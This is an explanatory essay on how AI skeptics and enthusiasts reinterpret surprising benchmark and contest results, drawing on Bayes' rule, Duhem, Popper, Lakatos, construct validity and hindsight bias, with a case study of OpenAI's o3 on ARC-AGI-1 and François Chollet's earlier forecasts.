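# How AI skeptics and enthusiasts reinterpret surprising results

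## The two camps, their tests and the charge of moving the goalposts

Public arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often begin with a surprising result, such as a program winning a contest, topping a test or solving a problem that experts had thought beyond it. Skeptics then explain why the result counts for less than it seems to, and enthusiasts often claim more than it shows. Both responses are reinterpretations, and some reinterpretations are correct. The usual complaint about the bad ones is that the speaker is moving the goalposts, which means changing one's own standard after a system meets or misses it, without saying so or without a reason that would have held beforehand.

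In September 2026, both camps were criticized over how they defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence. The term roughly means a system that can match people across the whole range of mental work, though definitions vary. OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without defining it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the current approach to AI, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester, an advisory firm that thinks a weak form of AGI is here, also criticized Marcus. Its analysts objected that he had helped write one definition of AGI but was now using a different, harder list of ten requirements, several of which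 looked to them more like superintelligence.

According to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly has one. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips for Astra and put $30 billion into the company in February, but adds that none of this makes the claim false. The other parties have interests too. Marcus has staked his reputation on the limits of current methods, and Forrester's post closes by inviting clients to book a session. Such interests are a good reason to examine a claim more closely, but they don't settle whether it is true.

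### Skeptics and enthusiasts

A skeptic is someone who publicly doubted, before a given result, that current AI methods would produce it or that it would show general ability. An enthusiast is someone who publicly expected fast progress before the result, or who promotes it as a major advance. Many enthusiasts work for AI laboratories. Huang does not, but his statement was more categorical than anything OpenAI had said about its own model.

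These are roles in a dispute over a particular result, and the same person can play different ones in the same week. Marcus rejected the claim that Astra is AGI, but he called the model "pretty impressive" in an early reaction quoted by gleem in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He also wrote that it was "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build symbolic world models (explicit, program-like descriptions of how an environment works), because he had campaigned for them for nearly a decade. A well-known skeptic thus reinterpreted the other camp's success as evidence for his own theory, and readers can check that reinterpretation against the long public record of his campaign.

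On the other side, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and Satya Nadella runs Microsoft. Both have strong commercial reasons to promote AI, but Xataka's *Para Jensen Huang, "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra* reports that both have said AGI is still some way off. Expecting fast progress also doesn't mean welcoming it. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

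The words "before a given result" matter in both definitions. If someone said nothing until Astra came out and then called its scores trivial or inevitable, there is no earlier statement to compare that explanation with.

### Three kinds of test

Many of these disputes concern a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Others concern a contest for people or a research problem that nobody designed as a test. One example of each comes up often.

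ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, began in 2019. He meant the puzzles to be easy for people and to resist memorization. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", followed by a "before" with no "after". The solver has to work out the rule that links the pairs and draw the missing grid. In one of the public training puzzles, the "before" grids show green lines on a black background, some of which form closed loops. In every "after" grid, the black cells inside the loops have turned yellow and nothing else has changed. Most people see this in a few seconds. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the next puzzle uses a different rule, so a solver can't get far by learning this one. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the still grids with small games whose rules the player must discover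 by playing.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students write proofs for six problems over two days. The first problem of the first olympiad, in 1959, was to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. The proof can be short: any whole number that divides both 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 must also divide 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4), which always equals 1. Checking the first thousand values of n and finding no exception would not have been a proof. Modern problems are far harder, but they still require proofs. Markers now give each answer from 0 to 7 points, for a maximum total of 42. A complete proof earns 7, one with a small gap about 6, and real progress that falls short of a solution perhaps 1 or 2. The score needed for a gold medal varies from year to year because the jury sets it only after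 seeing the results.

The research problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left more than a thousand questions, many of them easy to state. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, catalogues them on a website, where each entry has a number, a statement of the problem, a status label and references to the literature. One entry concerns a conjecture by Erdős and Ernst Straus that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1. For n = 5, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The label "open" means that Bloom knows of no solution, but there may already be a proof in a journal he hasn't seen. This possible gap in his knowledge led to a mistaken claim in October 2025.

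Disputes over the three kinds of test are settled in different ways. A computer can compare an ARC-AGI grid with the stored answer. An olympiad proof needs expert markers, and two careful markers may differ by a point. An Erdős problem has no answer key, so someone has to check the argument and then search the literature to see whether the result is new.

Two technical matters can change what a score on any of these tests means. The first is contamination, the presence of the test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The 1959 fraction problem has had published solutions for decades, so a model that reproduces one has shown that it can recall a proof, not that it can find one. The IMO sets new problems every year, which protects against exact copies but not against similar problems in older contests. ARC-AGI keeps some puzzles secret for the same reason. Contamination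 is less obvious with Erdős problems, because a model may have read a solution that the keeper of the list has not.

A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it may use. One harness might give the model only each position in a game, while another might also let it keep notes from earlier moves or run programs. On launch day, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, and 99.9% in one with memory features from OpenAI. The Next Web attributes the gap to the harness, since the model was the same in both runs.

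Both camps can use contamination and the choice of harness in their arguments. A skeptic who suspects contamination has a discount, a reason to count a success as weaker evidence than it looks. An enthusiast who quotes the 99.9% without naming the harness has made an overclaim, a public claim that a result shows more than its evidence supports. People can check both by searching the training data for test problems, at least where the developer allows it, and by running the same model in two harnesses.

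### The AI effect

The charge that skeptics move the goalposts is much older than language models. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote in *Machines Who Think* (1979) that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that this was not thinking. People now call this the AI effect. A short version, named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler, usually reads "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said that he had been misquoted and had defined intelligence, not AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet, a definition that no machine could ever satisfy.

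Chess is the standard example, and what people said beforehand is unusually well documented. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined some 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips and scored each with rules that its engineers and their chess advisers had tuned. Many people said afterwards that this was brute force and had little to do with intelligence.

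The critics had a good argument for that response, even if it also fits the AI effect. If champion-level chess required general intelligence, as Hofstadter had guessed, then a machine that played at that level should have been able to do many other things. Deep Blue could play chess but couldn't hold a conversation or plan a journey, and nobody could have taught it to without building a different machine. The win therefore showed that chess at the highest level needs less general ability than people had assumed, and anyone could check this by looking at what the machine could do outside the match. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and was no skeptic, also complained in 1997 that the field had turned chess into a sport, as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

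Of the people discussed here, Hofstadter responded best to a surprising result. After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it did not. He stated his old belief, said it was wrong and explained why. Someone who called chess the summit of the intellect in 1980 and mere calculation in 1998, without acknowledging the change, would have reached the same conclusion but deserved much less trust.

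Marcus makes the same argument about language models in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. He writes that claims of AGI confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world, which he says has historically been at the centre of the idea. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he applied the point to Astra in September. His argument depends mostly on the history. If people did define AGI by flexibility before the scores came in, Marcus is holding claims of AGI to an old standard. The chess case also shows a limit to the argument. Deep Blue's critics could point to a long list of things the machine was unable to do, and a critic who discounts every new success must be able to produce such a list each time. If the list keeps getting shorter, the critic's argument becomes weaker, even if its wording stays the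 same.

### Lowering the bar

Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake to the AI effect. They lower the standard to fit the machine, or announce that a machine has met it when it has not. In an early example, a 1958 paper, Simon and Newell wrote that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create", and predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue's victory came about three decades after that deadline.

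Huang's use of "AGI" is a recent example. According to HotNews.ro's *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit*, in 2023 he described AGI as software that could pass tests approximating normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and expected it within five years. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it had been achieved. By then the test under discussion was whether an AI could build a company worth a billion dollars, and NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* notes that the company didn't have to last. The September post mentioned neither test. In the spring, Kahn (2026) had observed in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that nobody could agree on what the term means, which makes it easy to shift the definition. NDTV wrote, "The definition expands on Monday to fit whatever shipped on Sunday". Even Demis Hassabis, who co-founded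 Google DeepMind, has accepted that people are watering the definition down.

The obvious remedy for moving goalposts is to write the standard down first, and Forrester deserves credit for doing so. Its analysts published their criteria for "competent" AGI in August 2025, expected systems to meet them between 2026 and 2030, and applied them to Astra thirteen months later. But the criteria require only that a system work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is too low a standard for something called general. The analysts also overstated the surprise when they wrote that this stage had arrived a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible, since 2026 was within their own range.

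Changing one's mind about a test is therefore not wrong in itself. Hofstadter did it and was right, and Huang's critics would have had less to say if he had explained why his account no longer included the billion-dollar company. But a justified revision and an excuse can look much alike from the outside, since in both cases a person meets an unexpected result and says that the test never meant quite what people thought. How can a reader tell them apart?

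## How much a surprising result should change a belief

Before calling an explanation an excuse, a critic needs some idea of how much the result should have changed the belief of the person offering it. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives a way to calculate part of the answer.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.2 puts the odds on it at 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. A new result then changes the odds by a single multiplication:

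odds after the result = odds before the result × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if the claim is false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the result is six times as likely when the claim is true, the odds that the claim is true go up sixfold. If it is equally likely either way, the odds are unchanged, however impressive the result looks.

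Suppose a new system gets a high score on a set of puzzles. Before the test, an observer gave the claim that it can handle kinds of problems not found in its training a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1:4. She thinks a system with this ability would get a high score with probability 0.6, since it might still fail for other reasons, and a system without it would do so with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. Multiplying her odds by 6 gives 6:4, so her probability for the claim rises to 0.60.

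Then she learns that the system trained on similar puzzles. A system without the ability might now do well just by recognizing familiar patterns, so she raises the chance of that from 0.1 to 0.4. The ratio falls to 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 4, and the probability is 0.27. The same issue came up when OpenAI's o3 model scored well on ARC-AGI after training on some of the benchmark's public puzzles.

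A discount is therefore a claim about the second number, and it needs its own evidence. A skeptic who says "it trained on puzzles like these" is claiming that a system without general ability would often have passed too. People can test that by writing fresh puzzles of a different kind, or by giving the same training to a weaker system that nobody credits with the ability. If the weaker system still fails, 0.4 is too high. A suspicion should raise the second number less than an established fact would. If the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the system trained on similar puzzles, her second number is 0.25, halfway between 0.1 and 0.4, and her belief ends at about 0.38. Training might also raise the first number, because practice helps capable systems too. If the first number were 0.8 instead of 0.6, and the second were still 0.4, her belief would end at 0.33.

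Even after the full discount, her belief is a little stronger than when she started. To dismiss the score entirely, a skeptic would have to show that a system without the ability was just as likely to get it as a system with it. Enthusiasts tend to misjudge the same probability. Someone who calls the high score proof is assuming that a system without the ability had almost no chance of getting it. If that chance were 0.01, the ratio would be 60 and the belief would rise to 0.94, but using that figure requires evidence that systems without the ability almost never score so well.

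Two people can also follow the rule and disagree. With the original ratio of 6, a firm skeptic who starts at 0.05 ends at 0.24, while an enthusiast who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.86. So continued disagreement isn't a sign of bad faith. It is more worrying when somebody calls a result surprising but doesn't change their belief at all. In real disputes, nobody knows these numbers this precisely. The rule is useful mainly because people who apply it have to say which of the two chances they are arguing about.

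### Success and failure both have to count

Suppose the system in the example had got a low score instead. The observer gave a high score a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, so she thought a low score was likely, with probability 0.8. A system with the ability gets a low score with probability 0.4, so the probability that this system has the ability and gets a low score is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. After a low score, her belief that the system has the ability would fall from 0.2 to 0.08 ÷ 0.8 = 0.1.

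The average of her two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20, which is what she believed at the start. This would hold with any other numbers, because the probability of a claim is the probability that it is true and the result occurs, plus the probability that it is true and the result does not occur. So if one outcome would lower a belief, the other must raise it.

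Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, calls this the conservation of expected evidence. His essay of the same name begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how courts reasoned about them. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, since witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. They treated both fear in prison and the lack of it as further proof. A judge who reasons like this learns nothing from the accused woman's life or her fear, because he would reach the same verdict whatever he saw.

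The rule covers the size of the change as well as its direction. In the example, a failure would move the observer down by 0.10 and a success would move her up by 0.40, but she expects failure four times as often, so the expected changes cancel out. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general principle that a large chance of weak evidence one way balances a small chance of strong evidence the other way. For someone with a long record of predicting failures correctly, each expected failure therefore adds only a little support, while a rare success calls for a much bigger revision.

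The table shows how the example changes with the second number. In every row, the starting belief is 0.20 and a system with the ability has a 0.6 chance of a high score.

| Chance of a high score without the ability | Likelihood ratio of a high score | Belief after a high score | Belief after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
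| 0.6 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the bottom row, neither a high score nor a low one should change the belief. A skeptic who would have cited a failure on this test as proof that the system can't generalize can't consistently call the test worthless after a success. An enthusiast who would have blamed a low score on a bad harness is also constrained, because that excuse implies that capable systems often fail this test, which lowers the first number. If he thinks they pass only 20% of the time, against 10% for other systems, a high score raises the belief from 0.20 to only 0.33.

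### Why one result never refutes a belief alone

The example treats a single claim as if everything around it were settled. When a real prediction fails, any of several assumptions could usually be at fault. Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, explained this with a measurement of the speed of light. Newton's theory that light is a stream of tiny projectiles implied that it travels faster in water than in air. In the nineteenth century Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light is slower in water. The astronomer François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, expected it to settle whether light was a body or a wave.

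Duhem, a physicist himself, disagreed. Newton's prediction relied on the idea that light consists of projectiles, but also on assumptions about how water and air attract and repel them. Foucault had shown that something among these was wrong, but in Duhem's words "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't dissect the patient and has to guess the cause from symptoms that affect the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

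A skeptic who predicts a low score on a set of puzzles relies on a similar set of assumptions: the system lacks general ability, the puzzles are new to it, solving them requires general ability, and the harness gives no hints. A high score shows that at least one of these is false. An enthusiast whose favourite model fails also relied on assumptions, which may have included that the prompt was clear, the model had enough time, and the scoring program read the answers properly.

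The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further than Duhem, arguing in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body". On his view, people can hold on to any statement if they make drastic enough changes to their other beliefs, even if that means pleading hallucination. Philosophers often run the two arguments together as the Duhem–Quine problem, though they differ a good deal in scope. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's view does not imply that anyone can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else.

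Duhem thought some ways of rescuing a theory were more reasonable than others. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the projectile theory for years with one correction after another, and he gave it up after Foucault's measurement. Duhem wrote that logic did not force Biot to do so, but that he would have lacked good sense if he had resisted any longer. Good sense is a vague standard, as Duhem admitted, and both sides in a quarrel usually claim to have it. He thought nothing delayed good sense more than the vanity that makes people too indulgent towards their own system and too severe towards another's.

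Bayes' rule gives slightly more precise guidance than an appeal to good sense. When a prediction that rests on several assumptions fails, people should generally lower their confidence most in the assumptions they already doubted. It therefore matters which ones they doubted beforehand. A skeptic who was sure last week that the puzzles were new to the system needs a new reason to call that the weakest assumption now.

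### Popper and Lakatos on rescuing a theory

If people can nearly always reconcile a belief with a surprising result, the fact that someone has done so shows very little. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), the philosopher of science Karl Popper recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case, although he had never seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case, Adler's experience was presumably thousand-and-one-fold.

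Adler's theory bothered Popper because it fitted everything. It could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it just as easily as a man who dies trying to save the child. In the terms used above, the likelihood ratio was 1. Einstein, by contrast, made a risky prediction. His theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, which nobody would have expected without the theory. Astronomers would have refuted the theory if they had clearly failed to see the shift, but Arthur Eddington's expedition found it in 1919. Popper concluded that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions. A risky prediction is close to one with a low second number, although Popper wouldn't have put it that way, because he argued that every theory has a mathematical probability of zero whatever the evidence.

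Popper also described what people do when a risky prediction fails. They can add an assumption just to save the theory, or reinterpret the theory so that the result no longer refutes it. He said this is always possible but lowers or destroys the theory's scientific status. His example was Marxism, whose early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and turned out false. Marx's followers, he wrote, then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed.

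According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted changes to a theory's surrounding assumptions if they aimed at new predictions that could fail. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory gave for it, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They added the planet only to save the theory, but they could also calculate from the motion of Uranus where to look for it, and in 1846 they found Neptune there. Later they tried the same repair for Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and named the supposed planet Vulcan. This repair was as respectable as the first because it could also fail, but astronomers searched for Vulcan and did not find it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a theory that replaced Newton's.

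The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper still expected scientists to abandon theories too easily. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) said that scientists have "thick skins" and rarely drop a theory just because some facts contradict it. He argued that if Popper had asked Newtonians what experiment would make them abandon Newton's theory, some would have been as unable to answer as some Marxists.

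Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes over time. A programme has a "hard core" of central claims, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, the hard core was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation, and the belt included assumptions about unseen planets and the bending of light in the atmosphere. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it led to the discovery of unexpected facts. Edmond Halley, for instance, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return decades later, and it did. In a degenerating programme, supporters invent new theories only to accommodate facts they already know.

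The distinction suits arguments about AI fairly well. The belief that current methods will never produce general ability can be a hard core, and so can the belief that they soon will. If a skeptic attributes a model's high score to training on similar puzzles, predicts that it will do badly on new ones, and is right, her programme has progressed. If she explains every success in a new way and none of her explanations leads to a prediction, it is degenerating. An enthusiast who gives a new reason each time a predicted date is missed is in the same position, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock has listed the usual reasons.

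Lakatos did not think it dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to turn it round, as long as its supporters "keep the record public". He also wanted critics to be patient with young programmes, which may take decades to start producing results. But he gave no deadline, so someone who is losing the argument can always ask for more time, and readers can tell only from the public record how often they have asked before.

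### Whether a test measures what people say it measures

People often argue about one assumption in the bundle, construct validity, which is the degree to which a test score is evidence for claims about the thing they care about. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't measure something like personality directly and have to build a test that stands in for it. Researchers face the same difficulty with "reasoning" in a language model.

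For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested ideas, so only about two in five papers used a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a small lead on one of the other benchmarks could easily be noise.

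The review covered only papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it left out many benchmarks that companies release without peer review. One reviewer did the main reading of most papers, and agreement between reviewers on a sample of 46 was moderate. More importantly, an average over 445 benchmarks is a poor reason to dismiss a particular score, so a skeptic has to say what is wrong with that specific test.

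Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, as an example. Its makers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and they scored a model by whether its short final answer was correct. But a model also has to read the problem and do the arithmetic, so it can fail even when its reasoning is sound. It can also succeed through memorization. When other researchers wrote similar new problems, scores dropped significantly, probably because contamination had raised the old scores. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more doubtful about using it to support claims about logical reasoning in general.

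A test can also be valid for people but much less valid for models. AIME, an American math competition often used as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on them may still struggle with larger numbers. Other tests can underestimate a model's ability. In the review, 21.1% of the benchmarks used answers in a structured format such as JSON, a standard layout for data. Some models have trouble producing that format, so a low score may show only that difficulty.

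Researchers can also check a benchmark against others, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates with mathematics. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together, which psychologists call convergent validity. Those scores should also follow a different pattern from scores for other abilities, which they call discriminant validity. If a model's mathematics score rises only when all its other scores rise, the benchmark may be measuring something broader, such as how well the model follows instructions. This check can support or undermine the case for discounting a surprising result, and nobody has to guess at the motives of the person who made that case.

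### Five questions to ask of an explanation

A reader can ask five questions when a skeptic discounts a surprising result or an enthusiast boasts about one. None is decisive, because each can miss something.

1. Did the speaker give the reason before the result? If so, nobody can say that it was made up to fit. But a reason found late may still be true. Some flaws come to light only when people look through the answers, and a scoring error is no less real because nobody suspected it in advance.

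2. Can other people check it independently? Anyone can write fresh puzzles, whereas "it must have seen the answers somewhere" is hard to test from outside. The difficulty here is that developers often keep their training data secret. A true explanation may then be impossible to check, through no fault of the person who gives it.

3. Does the speaker apply it equally to welcome results? People look harder for flaws in results they dislike, and so they find more of them there. The scrutiny should be equal, though the conclusions need not be. Memorized answers can explain a high score but hardly ever a low one, so a fair-minded person may bring up contamination mostly after successes. An inconsistent person can also be right about the case at hand.

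4. Does the explanation predict something new? This is the test that Neptune passed and Vulcan failed. It works less well for accidents that happen once, like a wrong entry in an answer key, which may be the whole explanation and imply almost nothing about the next test. It is also too easy to pass with a safe prediction, such as that the next model will make some mistakes.

5. Does the speaker admit the missed expectation? Hofstadter did so after Deep Blue's win in 1996, and readers could see exactly what he had changed his mind about. But an admission costs little if the person goes on making the same mistake, and somebody too proud to make one may still have the right explanation. Someone who made no prediction has nothing to admit, and may escape criticism for that reason alone.

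## Find what was said before the result: o3 on ARC-AGI-1

Memory is an unreliable way to tell whether a speaker gave an explanation before the result. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how much they had expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) measured it in *I Knew It Would Happen* by asking students in Israel about Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union.

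Before each trip, the students gave a probability to each of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. Nobody told them there would be a second session. Weeks or months after the trip, the researchers asked them to fill in the questionnaire again with the numbers they had originally given. Students who had forgotten a number were asked to write the one they would have given at the time. Finally, the students marked which events they thought had happened.

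In all, 119 students answered both times. For events they thought had happened, about three quarters of them mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered probabilities that were too low, which could easily be chance. The students also forgot how often the news had surprised them. By their own account, a tenth of the events they had originally given no chance did happen, but hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance did.

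Second-hand accounts can also be wrong. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) told intelligence analysts that the study had found the bias grew with time for both kinds of event. Fischhoff and Beyth had in fact reported that it fell for events that had not happened, from 64% after two weeks to 51% after the longer gap. The CIA chapter also reports that warning people about hindsight bias did not help them correct it, and recommends asking oneself, "If the opposite outcome had occurred, would I have been surprised?"

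So a skeptic who remembers always thinking that brute force would beat a test, or an enthusiast who remembers expecting the success, may be sincere but mistaken. The first step in judging either is to find a dated statement from before the result and read all of it. François Chollet's is unusually easy to find because he spent most of an hour and a half discussing ARC-AGI in public six months before OpenAI's o3 model did well on it.

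### Chollet's forecasts in June 2024

In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop on the day they launched the ARC Prize. The prizes totaled more than a million dollars, with the main award for a program that scored 85% on hidden puzzles. Patel asked what it would mean if the biggest large language model (LLM) of the following year scored 80%. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that this would happen, and that if it did, one would have to look at how the model achieved it. He said a model trained on millions or billions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memorization, but conceded that this might work because his benchmark had flaws.

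He also said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to a task unlike anything in its training data.

His doubts came from his theory that LLMs store a huge number of small programs and, when given a problem, fetch one that fits. In his view, they can't put together a new program for a new problem, partly because a model normally stops learning once its training ends. A bigger model would store more programs but have the same limit. He proposed a hybrid system that searches through possible programs, using a neural network to suggest which ones to try, and said that "something like this would solve ARC."

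Patel replied with the view of friends who expected AGI within a couple of years. They agreed that LLMs lacked deliberate reasoning, but thought it would be fairly easy to add through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for chains of reasoning that end in the right answer. Chollet called deliberate reasoning "the very hard and unobvious part".

About 38 minutes in, Patel asked Chollet whether a model that scored 80% within a year would put us on track for AGI. Chollet said, "Quite possibly, yes", as long as nobody had trained it on material meant to anticipate the test. Much later, he considered a system that solved the puzzles after learning only "core knowledge", the basic ideas about objects, counting and physics that small children have. He said it would not necessarily be AGI, but would probably be a huge milestone on the way.

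A promotional clip of the first answer went out on 13 June. Patel (2024) titled it *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI*, changing "quite possibly" to "probably" and leaving out the training condition. The title is also about having AGI, whereas in the published transcript Patel asks only whether we would be on track for it. In the clip's own transcript, which is less favorable to Chollet, the question is simply "then AGI". Someone may have tidied up the published version, or the transcription software may have missed some words in the clip, so a critic who wants to use the quotation should listen to the recording. Chollet states his condition immediately in both versions, but someone who remembered only the title would think in December that he had broken a plain promise.

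### The result and its price

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which Chollet wrote, gives results on 100 "semi-private" puzzles. The organizers keep these off the internet, but a company's servers receive them when its model takes the test. OpenAI chose two settings, one with 6 attempts per puzzle and one with 1,024. As far as outsiders could tell, the attempts were independent and the most common answer counted as o3's answer.

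| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens used in total | Cost per puzzle (estimate of December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, or 300 of its 400 puzzles.

Cost figures for o3 need dates because the model had no official price and ARC Prize has changed its estimate twice. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, reported a launch cost of $20 a puzzle for the cheaper setting in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). In March 2025, ARC Prize began basing its estimate on the much higher price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. Knoop called that a closer comparison, though still a proxy, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier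 to run than originally estimated*. The current estimate uses o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

ARC Prize seems to have left one old cost estimate in place when it last revised its figures. On launch day, Willison (2024) recorded in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that a six-attempt run on 400 public puzzles had cost $6,677. ARC Prize now lists $66,772 for the same run, but the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900 at the o3-pro price. The counts of attempts and tokens are safer to quote than the dollar figures.

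On any of these estimates, o3 was expensive. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. High cost is a good argument against using o3 for ordinary work, but a weaker argument against the claim that it can adapt to new problems. When Chollet told Patel what would count as cheating, he talked about training data and did not mention price. o3 had also already reached 75.7% with six attempts, so the highest spending added only the last 12 points.

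Comparing o3 with people may understate how impressive its score was. Chollet had told Patel that average people scored about 85%, slightly below o3's 87.5%. Mitchell points out that this human figure came from parts of the training set, where the puzzles are meant to be easier. People might do worse on the puzzles that o3 faced.

### "A genuine breakthrough", but not AGI

Chollet called the result "surprising" and "a genuine breakthrough". He wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before, and that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

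In June, Chollet had said that a high score would mean less if the developers had trained the model to anticipate the test. OpenAI then admitted to training o3 on 300 of the test's own practice puzzles. Chollet could have used this to explain the score away, but he only reported the training and said that nobody yet knew how much it had helped. His June remarks support that decision. The cheating he described then involved hundreds of thousands of handmade puzzles, multiplied by software into perhaps hundreds of millions, and he agreed when Patel suggested that some tuning was legitimate. Training on 300 puzzles technically breaks the condition he gave Patel, but it is on a far smaller scale than the case that worried him.

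"Not AGI" was probably not a new standard, since he had said nearly the same thing late in the June interview about a system with much purer training than o3's. His earlier "Quite possibly, yes" suggests otherwise, but it came with the condition, and in the published transcript it answered a question about being on track. He seems to have been consistent about what the test could prove but careless in one answer. The organizers also invited confusion by adding "AGI" to the benchmark's name for the prize, and Knoop called the benchmark a unique test of AGI in the June interview.

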